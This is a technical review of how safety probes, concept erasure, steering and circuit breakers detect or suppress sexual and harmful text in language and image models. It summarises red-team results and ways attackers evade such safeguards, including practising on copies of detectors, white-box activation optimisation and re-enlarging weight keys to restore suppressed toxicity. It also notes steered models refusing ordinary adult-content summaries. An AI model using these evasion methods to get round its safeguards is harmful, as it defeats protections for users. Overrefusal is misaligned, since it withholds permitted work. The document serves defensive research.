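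DeepMind acknowledges that its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Google has nevertheless deployed probes based on this work in user-facing Gemini products. This is reasonable because a probe adds almost no computation and many people who misuse a model do not try to disguise their requests. When choosing the threshold, the team weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. An operator looking for text that sexualises children might reverse those weights.

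### Anthropic's 198,000 attempts

The largest human test of a system that includes a probe comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which covers requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's previous system used separate classifiers for the prompt and the completion, and red-teamers defeated it with exchanges in which each half looked harmless alone. A single classifier that judged the completion together with its prompt roughly halved the rate at which red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities.

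Whether text is sexual can depend on context. For example, an earlier euphemism can change the meaning of a mild sentence. A probe has an advantage here because the activations it uses are computed partly from the prompt.

Training a probe to judge unfinished text raises a problem with the labels. Annotators label a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score after every token. Suppose an explicit story and a permitted one share the same opening. Ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score halfway between the two classes throughout that opening, although nothing in it breaks the rule. Anthropic's solution is to weight the tokens by the probe's own scores:

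wₜ = e^(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ e^(zₛ/τ)

loss = Σₜ wₜ ℓₜ

Here zₜ is the average score over the 16 tokens ending at token t, ℓₜ is the usual logistic loss for that score, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Anthropic set τ to 1.

Suppose an explicit story has only two positions, an innocent opening that scores −3 and an explicit passage that scores 3. Their losses are about 3.05 and 0.05. A plain average gives a loss of 1.55, so training would push the opening's score up. With Anthropic's weights, the opening gets just 0.2% of the weight and the loss is only 0.06. If the label were "permitted", the same scores would give a loss of 3.04. The method therefore adds little loss for a low score early in an explicit story, but a lot for a confident false alarm. This suits a system that cuts off the text as soon as the probe fires.

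Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges by red-teamers whose work was not used in training. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. That rate rose when the team removed the averaging or the weighting. The probe did better than a small separate classifier and almost as well as one three times that size, built on Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific questions. For a sexual-text probe, the nearest equivalent would be health questions. The red-teamers wrote these attacks against other systems, so the test does not show how well the probe resists attacks designed to beat it.

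For the live test, Anthropic used the probe as the first of two detection stages and combined its score with the Haiku classifier's. The red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as the answer a model without safeguards would give.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | Refusals in production |
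|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and completion classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The system with the probe had the lowest rate and needed 3.5% as much computation as the oldest one. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on it in total, and the one successful attack took 30 hours to find. None found an attack that worked on all eight questions.

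One vulnerability is too few to rank the systems with confidence. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments to red-teamers between tests. The red-teamers did not attack the probe alone, so the results do not separate its contribution from the classifier's.

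The count of vulnerabilities also depends on how hard people look. In the bounty programme, nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions for the two-classifier system in the third row. Experts outside the programme later found one, with considerable effort and automated tools. Such an attack could also be found for the system with the probe.

A test with sexual text would need a stricter definition of failure. Someone who wants to build a weapon needs correct answers to many questions, so a weapons test can reasonably count only attacks that work repeatedly. But a single completion that sexualises a child is already a failure. An equally good detector would therefore show many more failures per thousand attempts, and the average time to find one might be closer to Redwood's minutes than to Anthropic's hundreds of hours.

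Weapons requests are also easier to defend against than requests for erotica, because an error may make a weapons recipe useless, while badly written erotica is still sexual text. The disguises that got past Anthropic's older system made the model worse at its task. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another.

### Sexual prompts for image generators

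A study of image generators includes sexual content directly. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AEIOU*, detect forbidden prompts from the activations of the text encoder, the network that turns a prompt into vectors for the image generator. Each layer of the encoder has several attention heads, small units that gather information from the tokens. For every head, the team calculated a concept direction from the difference between the class averages, adjusted for covariance. A new prompt's score is the average over all heads:

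score = (1 / LH) Σ (c · u) / |u|

where L is the number of layers, H the number of heads in each, c a head's output for the prompt, and u that head's direction.

On the most widely used encoder, this detector caught 98.3% of forbidden prompts and wrongly flagged 0.85% of harmless ones. The forbidden prompts covered sex, violence, hate and other categories. For sexual prompts, accuracy was 99.6%, or 99.9% when the team calculated a separate direction for each category. With only ten training examples, the detector still caught 92% of forbidden prompts, with 2.8% false positives.

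The harmless prompts made the task easy because they were captions of everyday photographs, and the team had removed every caption with a sensitive word. The false-positive rate on these captions is a poor guide to how often the detector would wrongly flag a prompt for an anatomical drawing or a romantic scene.

The team then attacked the detector with 100 sexual or bloody prompts in two tests. In the first, the attacker could only submit prompts and look at the results. In the second, the attacker also had a copy of the text encoder and knew how the detector worked. The table shows how many attacks produced an image that at least two of three human judges considered forbidden.

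| Attacker | Keyword filter only | AEIOU | AEIOU after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can only submit prompts | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Has the encoder and knows the defence | 75% | 28% | 6% |

Wang and colleagues retrained the detector after adding 25 successful attacks to the training data, each with 50 times the normal weight. This was one round of the attack-and-retrain loop, with real prompts instead of soft prompts. It made the attack method that produced those examples much less successful, but it does not show how well the detector would resist a different method. With only 100 prompts, a measured success rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

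Successful prompts were also less similar in meaning to the originals when the attacker had to avoid the detector, and even less similar after retraining. The attack on AEIOU needed nearly 50 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with less than 10 for the ordinary version. That is more than most home computers have, but anyone can rent a suitable machine.

These results probably overstate how well a similar probe would work in a chat model. A text encoder processes a finished prompt that describes one picture. Everything the prompt contributes to the picture must pass through the encoder, so an attacker has to hide the sexual content from the detector while keeping it available to the image generator. In a chat model, the sexual content may first appear in the completion, long after an innocent prompt. *AEIOU* is good evidence that sexual content is readable from a short description and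 that some attackers struggle to conceal it there, but it is weak evidence about detecting sexual content in completions.

### Attacks that the training data did not contain

AEIOU also did well on unfamiliar attacks. A version trained without any disguised prompts still caught at least 98% of the prompts from each of five attack methods. Transfer seems to be much worse in chat models. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch et al., 2024) found that probes trained to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed transferred poorly between families of attack. If different attacks change the activations in different ways, a probe can learn to recognise one family and still miss another.

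The Gemini experiments support the same conclusion. One probe designed by an automated search missed 42% of known jailbreaks and 28% of the rewritten requests, while the attention probe missed 2% of the jailbreaks and 43% of the rewritten requests. A developer who tested only one kind of attack would have chosen the probe that was worse against the other. A red-team test for sexual text should therefore include whole families of attack that were left out of training.

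An attacker may make a prompt look harmless, so one proposed remedy is to read the activations after the model has begun its answer. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) is not evidence that this works, because Mitra added a note in November 2026 saying that errors in the evaluation code left the experimental results unsupported. The paper had originally reported that a probe on the first few tokens of the answer stopped almost all attacks of one kind that prompt-based defences had missed.

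According to the note, only the paper's theoretical argument still stands. If a defence intervenes only when the activations at one layer leave the region typical of harmless text, an attack that keeps them inside that region will always get past it. This is almost true by definition, and it does not show how hard such an attack is to find. The argument also applies during generation, so checking after every token would not stop an attack that keeps the activations in that region throughout.

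### Keeping the detector secret

An attacker can practise against a copy of a detector without sending any attempts to the service. Many companies run models whose weights are public, so anyone can download the same model, train a probe on similar data and get roughly the same concept direction as the company.

Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, try to make the copy less useful. They draw a random direction from a secret key, then retrain the model so that its activations point along this direction during harmful answers and away from it during harmless ones. The loss at each token of a harmful answer is

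KLₜ − λ rₜ cₜ

where cₜ is the cosine similarity between the activations and the secret direction, summed over the chosen layers. The weight rₜ rises over the course of the answer, because harmful content tends to become more explicit, and λ sets the strength of the effect. KLₜ measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's, so it limits the damage to other abilities. For harmless answers the minus sign becomes a plus. The monitor then checks how closely a new answer's activations align with the secret direction.

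The team tested the method on general harmful requests with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, and set every monitor to flag 1% of harmless answers. The table shows the share of harmful answers each monitor missed when the attacker ignored the monitor and when the attacker practised on a substitute. For the secret-direction monitor, the substitute used a different key.

| Monitor | Attacker ignores the monitor | Attacker practises on a substitute |
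|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary probe | 75% | 93% |
| Secret direction | 68% | 37% |

Practice helped attackers evade the ordinary probe, raising its miss rate from 75% to 93%, but it made their attacks on the secret direction less successful. Practising on several keys at once did not help either. Only 16 of 1,000 candidate attacks got past four monitors with different keys, and six of those 16 also got past a fifth.

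The comparison between 93% and 37% overstates the benefit of the secret direction, because an attacker can choose not to practise on a copy. Aremu and colleagues found that the ordinary attack escaped their monitor 68% of the time. The results for the two attacks may come from somewhat different sets of harmful answers, but they suggest that a sensible attacker would still succeed more often than not. The secret direction does remove much of the benefit of having a copy, but the retrained model lost up to 2.2 percentage points on standard tests of ability.

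The experiment assumed that attackers never learn whether the monitor has fired. That is realistic if a company only records suspicious answers for later review, but a service that blocks sexual text reveals the monitor's result each time, and a patient user can learn from it. The company could hide the result by letting the text through and acting later, but by then the user has already read it.

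### Text access and white-box access

These studies suggest that a probe's robustness depends heavily on the attacker's access. Someone who can only send text to a hosted model has to work by trial and error, while the operator can log the attempts, suspend the account, and add successful attacks to the training data. Anthropic's test shows that such a system can resist more than a thousand hours of skilled effort with very few serious failures, at least for weapons content and with a second classifier behind the probe, but also that one person can find a serious vulnerability in about 30 hours. Other users can copy a working prompt in seconds, so the operator has to find and fix the vulnerability quickly.

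Attackers who send text to the service are in a stronger position if they have a copy of its underlying model. The AEIOU and watermarking experiments both tested such attackers, and detectors that used existing directions failed often. A small company that runs an open model for adult role-play should plan for these attackers, whereas Anthropic and Google keep the weights of Claude and Gemini private. The attacks must still be written as text, which may be why retraining on successful attacks helped AEIOU so much.

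White-box access removes that limit too, because the attacker can optimise directly against the activations. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey et al., ICLR 2026) found that such an attacker could reduce the recall of harmfulness probes from 100% to 0%, though some designs resisted better. For a hosted service, this result warns of how a probe could fail but does not predict how often users will defeat it. Users of a published model can leave the probe out, so a block meant to survive publication has to be in the weights.

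## How can a concept be switched off inside a model?

Most methods for switching off a concept start from the concept direction that a probe has found. They then change either the model's activations while it writes or its weights beforehand. The more a method removes besides the concept, the more it tends to damage text that the policy permits.

### Removing one direction

The simplest method is projection, which removes the part of an activation vector that lies along the concept direction. For a direction u of length one, the new vector is

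h' = h − (h·u)u

Suppose the concept's direction is u = (0.6, 0.8) and the model's internal state is h = (4, 3). Their dot product is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8, so projection subtracts 4.8u = (2.88, 3.84) and leaves h' = (1.12, −0.84), whose dot product with u is zero. If the same projection is applied to every text, a probe that reads only this direction gives them all the same score, however explicit they are.

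But suppose the concept can also be read along v = (1, 0), perhaps because one direction tracks anatomical words and the other tracks the plot. The projection lowers the score along v from 4 to 1.12 because the two directions overlap. A probe on v with a threshold of 1 would still fire, and the model's later layers can use v just as well as a probe can.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, use a one-sided version that subtracts only positive scores:

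h' = h − max(0, h·u)u

This leaves text alone if it already scores below zero.

A projection at one layer may not last, because every later layer adds to the residual stream and can write the concept back, for example from the activations of earlier tokens. Developers can repeat the projection after each layer or build it into the weights. If a layer's output is Wx and u is the concept's unit direction, replacing W with (I − uuᵀ)W removes the part of the output along u. If developers do this for every matrix that writes to the residual stream, the model needs no extra code while it runs, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the edited version.

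Removing one direction can look more successful than it is. In *From Latents to Wires*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used projection as a comparison method for removing a trained behaviour from an open language model. The behaviour disappeared on all five prompts used for tuning but reappeared on a held-out set of ten.

### Removing everything that a classifier can read

Iterative nullspace projection, which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes the leftover directions by repeating the projection. The researcher trains a linear classifier, projects out its direction, trains a new classifier on what remains, and continues until new classifiers do no better than guessing. In the two-number example, the first projection leaves every vector on a line along (0.8, −0.6). A second round would reduce every vector to (0, 0), erasing the concept and all other information. In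 a model with 4,096 numbers per vector, 50 rounds remove only 1.2% of the dimensions, but the model may need those dimensions for related subjects.

LEACE, a method from 2023, achieves a stronger result with a single, smaller change. It uses the difference between the class averages, δ = μ₊ − μ₋, and the covariance-adjusted probe direction, w = Σ⁻¹δ. For a yes-or-no concept, with μ as the overall average,

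h' = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·δ)] δ

In the earlier toy model, explicit texts average (2, 0.5) and permitted texts average (0, 1.5). If there are equally many of each, μ = (1, 1) and δ = (2, −1). For simplicity, we set w = δ. For the explicit average, the fraction in brackets is 2.5/5 = 0.5, so the formula subtracts (1, −0.5) and gives (1, 1). For the permitted average, the fraction is −0.5, and the result is also (1, 1).

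Once the two averages coincide, a linear classifier such as logistic regression, trained with a standard loss, can do no better than give every text the same probability. LEACE guarantees this only for linear classifiers, and the guarantee may not hold for a kind of erotica missing from the texts used to calculate the averages.

A nonlinear classifier can sometimes still tell explicit texts from permitted ones after LEACE. Suppose explicit texts lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and permitted ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. But multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for every explicit text and −1 for every permitted one. A small neural network can learn this rule, and so can the later layers of a language model, because they are also nonlinear.

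Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, try to remove whatever any classifier could use. They train an encoder that turns the activations h into a code z, and a decoder that rebuilds h from z and the concept label c. The training loss is

loss = |h − d(z, c)|² + λ × dependence(z, c)

where d is the decoder and the second term measures how much z reveals about the label. The decoder receives the label separately, so the encoder can leave the concept out of z without making the reconstruction worse. Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and z is fully independent of the label, z keeps everything about the text except the concept.

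Real training does not reach these ideal conditions exactly. The proof also assumes that the rest of the text's content is statistically independent of the concept, which is false for sexual text. Explicit stories contain far more romance and anatomy than other text, so the presence of either is evidence of explicit content. As Simai and colleagues note, perfectly erasing the concept is then incompatible with perfectly preserving the rest of the content. With any erasure method, a developer who wants no trace of sexual content in the activations must also remove some of the information about romance and anatomy.

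In the main tests, the team erased gender from models' representations of short biographies and checked whether a classifier could still identify the person's profession. With BERT, an older model, a new classifier identified gender correctly only about 56% of the time, roughly chance, while accuracy on profession was about 74%. The strongest rival method reached 61% on profession at a similar level of erasure. These results are good for classification, but a language model can't continue writing from the code z, so the team used the decoder to steer generated text instead.

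### Testing whether the model uses the concept

Researchers can also use erasure to test whether a concept that a probe can read affects what the model writes. In amnesic probing, a method that Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed in 2021, the researcher erases the concept, lets the model continue from the altered activations, and measures how much its predictions change. Any edit disturbs the model, so the researcher also removes the same number of random directions and compares the two results.

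Suppose a model writes explicit completions for 60% of a set of prompts. If removing ten concept directions lowers the rate to 20%, but removing ten random ones lowers it only to 58%, that is good evidence that the model relies on something in the concept directions. If removing the concept directions lowered the rate only to 57%, it would achieve very little, even if a probe on them was 99% accurate. Shah and colleagues got a result like this with their 55 harm directions.

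If removing the concept with a linear method changes nothing, the model may still be relying on nonlinear traces of it. If the edit makes explicit completions rarer, it may have done so by removing romance. Counting how often the model still writes permitted love scenes would help to check for this.

### Steering during generation

The simplest kind of steering adds the same multiple of a direction d to the activations at every token:

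h' = h + αd

A negative α pushes every token away from the concept by the same amount. With the direction u from above and α = −3, a token that scores 4.8 drops to 1.8 and may still lead to explicit text, while an ordinary token that scores 0.2 drops to −2.8, which may be far outside the normal range. A more negative α would prevent the explicit text but distort ordinary tokens more.

Simai and colleagues measured this trade-off for toxic language on Qwen2.5-7B. They compared an ordinary added vector with their decoder, which shifts the activations by the difference between a non-toxic and a toxic reconstruction of the same code. Perplexity measures how poorly the original model predicts the text, so higher perplexity is a sign of less natural writing. The last column shows how similar the continuation is to the prompt.

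| Method and strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Similarity to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.163 | 3.44 | 0.387 |
| Added vector, 1 | 0.076 | 4.03 | 0.335 |
| Added vector, 2 | 0.029 | 6.60 | 0.264 |
| Decoder, 1 | 0.074 | 3.81 | 0.352 |
| Decoder, 2 | 0.037 | 4.77 | 0.303 |
| Decoder, 3 | 0.018 | 6.86 | 0.263 |

With the decoder, cutting toxicity by a little more than half raised perplexity by 11% and lowered similarity by 9%. Cutting it by 89% doubled perplexity and lowered similarity by about a third. The decoder did somewhat better than the added vector, but with both methods the last part of the reduction worsened the text by far the most. The same probably applies to sexual text, although toxicity is a different concept and often depends on a few offensive words.

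### Steering only when a probe fires

A developer can limit the damage by steering only when a probe detects the concept:

h' = h + α g(h) d

g(h) is 1 if the probe fires and 0 otherwise. A smoother version uses the probability from a logistic probe. In the earlier example of one million completions, the 0-or-1 gate would reduce the number of permitted completions that steering alters from all 999,000 to about 9,990, but the 100 explicit completions that the probe misses would get no steering. Steering after a false alarm may also do less harm than refusing, because the user still gets an answer. However, the user has no way of knowing that the answer is worse than it should be.

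The probe should read a layer before the one the developer steers. If it reads a later layer, the steering lowers the probe's score, and that low score may switch the steering off while the scene is still heading towards explicit text.

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, let the model's activations set the strength as well:

h' = h + (c·h + b)d

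Each layer has its own vector c and number b. If c = −d and b = 0, this is projection, which subtracts more from vectors with a higher score. Hsu and colleagues instead learn c and b from ten prompts with suitable completions, while keeping the model's weights frozen. For sexual text, a developer could pair prompts that usually lead to explicit scenes with permitted scenes. Training on these pairs would steer the model toward permitted scenes, whereas subtracting a direction only steers it away from the concept.

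The team compared the three kinds of steering on 11 tasks, including step-by-step arithmetic, translation and refusing toxic requests. All three methods used the same steering directions, and the table gives their average success rates.

| Model | Fixed strength | Scaled by a probe | Learned strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.3% | 49.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.1% | 67.7% | 86.5% |
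| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8% | 75.4% | 83.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.4% | 76.6% | 88.0% |

Scaling the steering by a probe brought almost no improvement. However, every prompt in this comparison called for the steered behaviour, so the scores don't measure how well a probe prevents steering on other text, which would be its main purpose in a chat service.

A fixed strength worked as well as a learned one for refusing toxic requests (95% and 94.5%), the task most like blocking sexual text. The learned strength helped much more with harder tasks, raising the success rate for step-by-step arithmetic from 42% to 76%. Rewriting an explicit scene as a good permitted one is probably closer to the harder tasks. A learned strength can also vary within an answer, which a fixed strength cannot do. Hsu and colleagues made one part of an output more positive and another more negative. A developer might use this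 to tone down one scene without changing the rest of the story.

Successful steering does not show that the direction represents the concept. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, random directions with a learned strength still succeeded about 63% of the time on average, compared with 25% for those with a fixed strength. Learning the strength apparently lets training find some useful effect in almost any direction. Developers who want to use one direction for both monitoring and steering should test it separately for each.

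### Instructions and sparse autoencoders

Telling the model to avoid a subject is even simpler, and it often works better than steering. Wu and colleagues compared the two on everyday concepts, using requests rewritten to draw the concept out. A judge gave each answer three marks from 0 to 2, for avoiding the concept, following the request and writing fluently. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any mark is low. For example, a fluent answer that avoids the concept but mostly ignores the request might get marks of 2, 0.5 and 2, for a score of 1.

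On Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, a written instruction scored 1.26 and the team's best steering vector scored 1.03. The instruction also scored higher on all the smaller models. The tests used cooperative conditions, and the ranking may change when users try to override the instruction. Still, a developer should compare steering with a written instruction before concluding that steering is worth its side effects.

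Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, offer a more selective kind of suppression. If zᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ is the vector that the autoencoder uses to represent it, a developer can remove a chosen set S of features with

h' = h − Σ zᵢwᵢ, summed over the features in S

Removing features this way changes nothing when none of them is active, so the method has a kind of built-in gate. In principle, a developer could remove a feature for graphic scenes and keep one for contraception. But a concept may be spread over many features, and the autoencoder never rebuilds h perfectly, so some of the concept can remain in the part it misses.

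In a benchmark that Wu and colleagues cite, sparse autoencoder features steered two Gemma-2 models poorly, scoring between 0.14 and 0.19 out of 2. The team's own trained vectors scored between 0.61 and 0.89, and written instructions scored between 0.70 and 1.08. The tests measured how well each method could add a concept to an answer. Removing a concept may be easier, since the model only has to stop doing something, but the scores don't directly measure removal.

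### A test on sexual text

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, suppressed sexual content in a model that they had designed to be easier to edit. At each token, the model compares its final activations with 16,384 learned vectors called prototypes. Each prototype corresponds to a kind of context that recurs in the training data. One of them, for example, responds to passages about water and favours words such as "rivers" and "lakes". The most similar prototypes then contribute to the score of every possible next token:

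token scores = W r + Σ aᵢ W pᵢ

Here pᵢ is a prototype, aᵢ is its similarity to the activations, and r is what the active prototypes leave unexplained. The matrix W converts a vector into one score per token.

The team found 86 sexual prototypes, 0.52% of the total, by comparing the words that each prototype favours with a list of keywords. During generation, they subtracted five times each sexual prototype's contribution. A prototype that would have added 0.4 W p instead adds (0.4 − 2) W p = −1.6 W p, which steers the model away from the words that the prototype favours.

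They generated 50,000 pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair used the same prompt and random seed, but only one was generated with suppression. Another language model scored the sexual content of each text from 0 to 2. A score of 0 meant little or none, 1 meant the text was clearly about sexuality but restrained, including clinical and policy discussion, and 2 meant a concrete sexual scene. Suppression lowered the average score from 0.668 to 0.154. Writing quality, also scored from 0 to 2, was almost unchanged, averaging 1.010 without suppression and 1.003 with it.

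| Score without suppression | Pairs | Score of 0 with suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17,170 | 15,110 (88%) |
| 1 | 32,275 | 26,754 (83%) |
| 2 | 555 | 475 (86%) |

The other 80 texts in the last row fell to 1. This large effect on the most explicit texts is the best direct evidence that a developer can suppress sexual writing by changing a small part of a model. But those 555 texts account for only about 4% of the fall in the average. Nearly all the rest came from texts that had scored 1, which the method suppressed about as often as explicit scenes. The score does not separate clinical discussion from mild innuendo, so it can't show how much health information disappeared. Under a policy that permits sexual education, some of this suppression would be a mistake.

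The selected prototypes suggest the same problem. The one labelled "Explorations of gender and sexuality" is associated with words such as "woman", "transgender" and "lesbian", and another covers sexual health and relationships. Ley and colleagues acknowledge that keyword matching produced false positives and leave stricter selection to future work. A person could review 86 prototypes in an afternoon, which is an advantage over a model whose directions have no labels.

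Some of the published completions also change the subject. One suppressed text moved from an opening about sexual images to camera settings, and another turned to Japanese writing and then to the world economy. The judge gave both a sexual-content score of 0 and the same quality score as the originals. Because the quality score measures fluency and coherence, suppression could count as successful even if the model answered a question about contraception with a readable paragraph about cameras.

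Stronger suppression, subtracting 20 times the prototypes' contribution instead of five, brought the sexual-content score close to zero but made the writing much worse. Suppression acts only on the final step, where the model turns activations into words. Earlier layers still represent the sexual content, and a probe could presumably still detect it there.

Developers cannot easily add this design to an existing model. When the team fitted prototypes to a small model that was already trained, they matched real text much less closely than prototypes trained together with the model. Training a large model this way from the start takes little extra computation, and the team's models stayed within 2.5 percentage points of ordinary ones on standard tests. But the team's largest model has only 1.6 billion parameters, and its writing was mediocre on average even without suppression, so small losses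 in quality may have been hard to see.

### Closing components in an image generator

Jin and colleagues removed nudity from the images generated by FLUX.2 [klein], an open model with four billion parameters, by closing components in its text encoder, which means setting their output to zero. A program closes the components that seem to contribute most to the target and generates the image again, and a judge checks whether the target is still there. If it is, the program finds the components that now produce it and closes those too. It has to repeat this because a model often has several ways of producing the same thing.

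The team started from a version of the generator that they had already edited to render a nude portrait of a fictional adult. To remove the nudity, they closed 266 more components over 79 rounds. After they had closed 148 of those components, the figure wore grey bodywear, which the judge still counted as a failure. After all 266, it wore ordinary clothes.

This is weak evidence of general removal because the team used one prompt with a fixed random seed, and the program used the same image to decide when to stop. Single-direction projection failed on held-out examples, which suggests that another pose, a painting or a differently worded request might still produce nudity. The result also doesn't show whether the edited generator could still draw an anatomical diagram.

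### Damage to other abilities

Jin and colleagues measured side effects in language models and found them much larger when the targeted behaviour had several separate routes through the network. In one experiment, they trained a model to give a wrong answer whenever a certain phrase appeared. When they placed this behaviour in a single layer, removing it meant switching off nine components, and scores on standard tests hardly changed. When they spread it over three layers, the method switched off 315.

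The second edit removed the behaviour, but the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction fell from 79% to 54%. The program then reopened 167 components that did not need to stay closed, which raised the share only to 65%. The original model passed all ten held-out tasks related to the behaviour, while the edited model passed five before the reopening and six after it. Sexual content appears in fiction, medicine, law, jokes and news, so it probably resembles the spread-out behaviour more than the one in a single layer.

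Broad tests can miss damage of this kind. Hsu and colleagues steered models towards one task and measured their performance on all 11 tasks. General instruction-following barely declined, but performance on some narrower tasks became much worse. Models steered to refuse toxic requests also began refusing to summarise adult content. The team notes that this may sometimes be desirable, but it would be a fault on a service that permits adult fiction. A developer who suppresses sexual text and then checks only general ability could easily miss that the model has become bad at answering questions about contraception.

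## Does a switched-off concept stay off under attack?

A developer can stop a model from writing sexual text by removing the ability, which destroys whatever the model uses to write such text, or by suppressing it, which leaves the ability in place but keeps the model from using it. The two look the same in ordinary tests because explicit completions stop either way. An attacker can bring back a suppressed ability with an unusual prompt, a soft prompt or a small change to the weights, but the model has to relearn a removed one.

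### What preference training left in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined what happens to toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a small early model, when developers train the model to avoid it. They trained a linear probe on the last layer's activations, averaged over all tokens, and it separated toxic from ordinary comments with 94% accuracy. They then used the probe's direction to search the model's weights.

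Each layer of GPT-2 medium contains a block that adds up 4,096 fixed vectors, each with its own strength:

block output = Σ σ(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the residual stream, vᵢ is a vector that makes certain words more likely, and kᵢ is a "key" that determines when vᵢ is active. The function σ turns negative inputs into values close to zero. Lee and colleagues collected the 128 vectors vᵢ closest to the probe's direction. Most of the examples they list made insults or swear words more likely, and one raised the probability of words for sexual acts. When they reduced the whole set to its main directions, two of the first three made sexual vocabulary more likely. The probe was trained on toxicity labels, so these results cover sexual language only where it overlaps with abuse.

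The team then applied direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a model on pairs of continuations to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They measured toxicity with an automated scoring tool on 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out very toxic text.

| Version of GPT-2 | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Probe direction subtracted during generation | 0.245 | 23.6 |
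| After preference training | 0.208 | 23.3 |
| After preference training, with seven keys enlarged | 0.458 | 23.3 |

Preference training more than halved toxicity but hardly changed the weights. Every set of weights, including the toxic vectors, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had together moved the residual stream x away from the toxic vectors' keys, so those vectors became less active. If x·k for one key k fell from 2 to 0.2, for example, making k ten times larger would bring it back to 2. Lee and colleagues enlarged seven keys in this way, and the model became as toxic as before, with no loss of fluency.

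GPT-2 medium is tiny by current standards, and companies now train models much more intensively to refuse, so the same edit might not work on a recent model. But the experiment shows that a large drop in forbidden output is weak evidence that the concept has been removed. Lee and colleagues suspect that the concept remains partly because the training method penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour. Projection and LEACE have a related limitation, since they delete the concept from the activations but leave most of the weights that recognise and express it unchanged.

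### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to make suppression harder to get round by training the model to lose its thread whenever it starts to write something harmful. They compare the activations h(x) of the model in training with the activations h₀(x) of a frozen copy of the original. There are two losses:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h₀(x), h(x))), for harmful text

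retain loss = |h₀(x) − h(x)|, for harmless text

The rerouting loss is zero once the new activations are at right angles to the old ones. If the original model's state was (4, 3), for example, a new state of (3, −4) would satisfy it. Projection removes one direction from the activations, while rerouting turns the whole vector, so the later layers receive a state that is little use for continuing the harmful text. The model then usually refuses or writes nonsense. The retain loss keeps the activations for harmless text where they were. At step t of T, the total is

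loss = α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss

where α sets the overall scale. Training therefore starts with rerouting alone and ends with equal weight on both.

Many harmful training examples contained only the answer, without the request, which teaches the model to reroute harmful writing even after its ordinary refusal has failed. The procedure took 20 minutes on one graphics processor. The table shows attack success rates on general harmful requests for two open models, before and after training.

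| Attack | Mistral-7B | With circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, plain request | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Another model rewrites the request | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Steering towards compliance | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Optimised input vectors | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |

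The last row is the closest to a soft-prompt test. General ability barely changed, but Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on 500 harmless requests from real conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, or about 20 more refusals. The results don't include a separate figure for romance or health questions.

Later evaluations were much less favourable. Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler reported in 2024 that after a few simple changes, the search for input vectors succeeded every time against models with circuit breakers. The original figures of 9.6% and 15.7% therefore seem to be low mainly because the search was weak. Zou and colleagues had also tested mainly single-turn conversations. In a study led by the company Scale AI, human red-teamers who spread their attacks over several turns succeeded far more often than the original tests suggested. Role-play that escalates over many turns would pose the same problem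 for a block on sexual text.

To use circuit breakers against sexual text, a developer would need to put explicit completions in the harmful set and text about romance, anatomy and sexual health in the harmless set. Zou and colleagues trained separate versions on six categories of harm and found that protection against an untrained category depended largely on how similar it was to the trained category. A version trained on weapons and fraud might therefore do little about erotica. A version trained on graphic erotica could also reroute answers about contraception, because the retain loss protects only the kinds of text in the harmless set.

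### Would a plain probe do as well?

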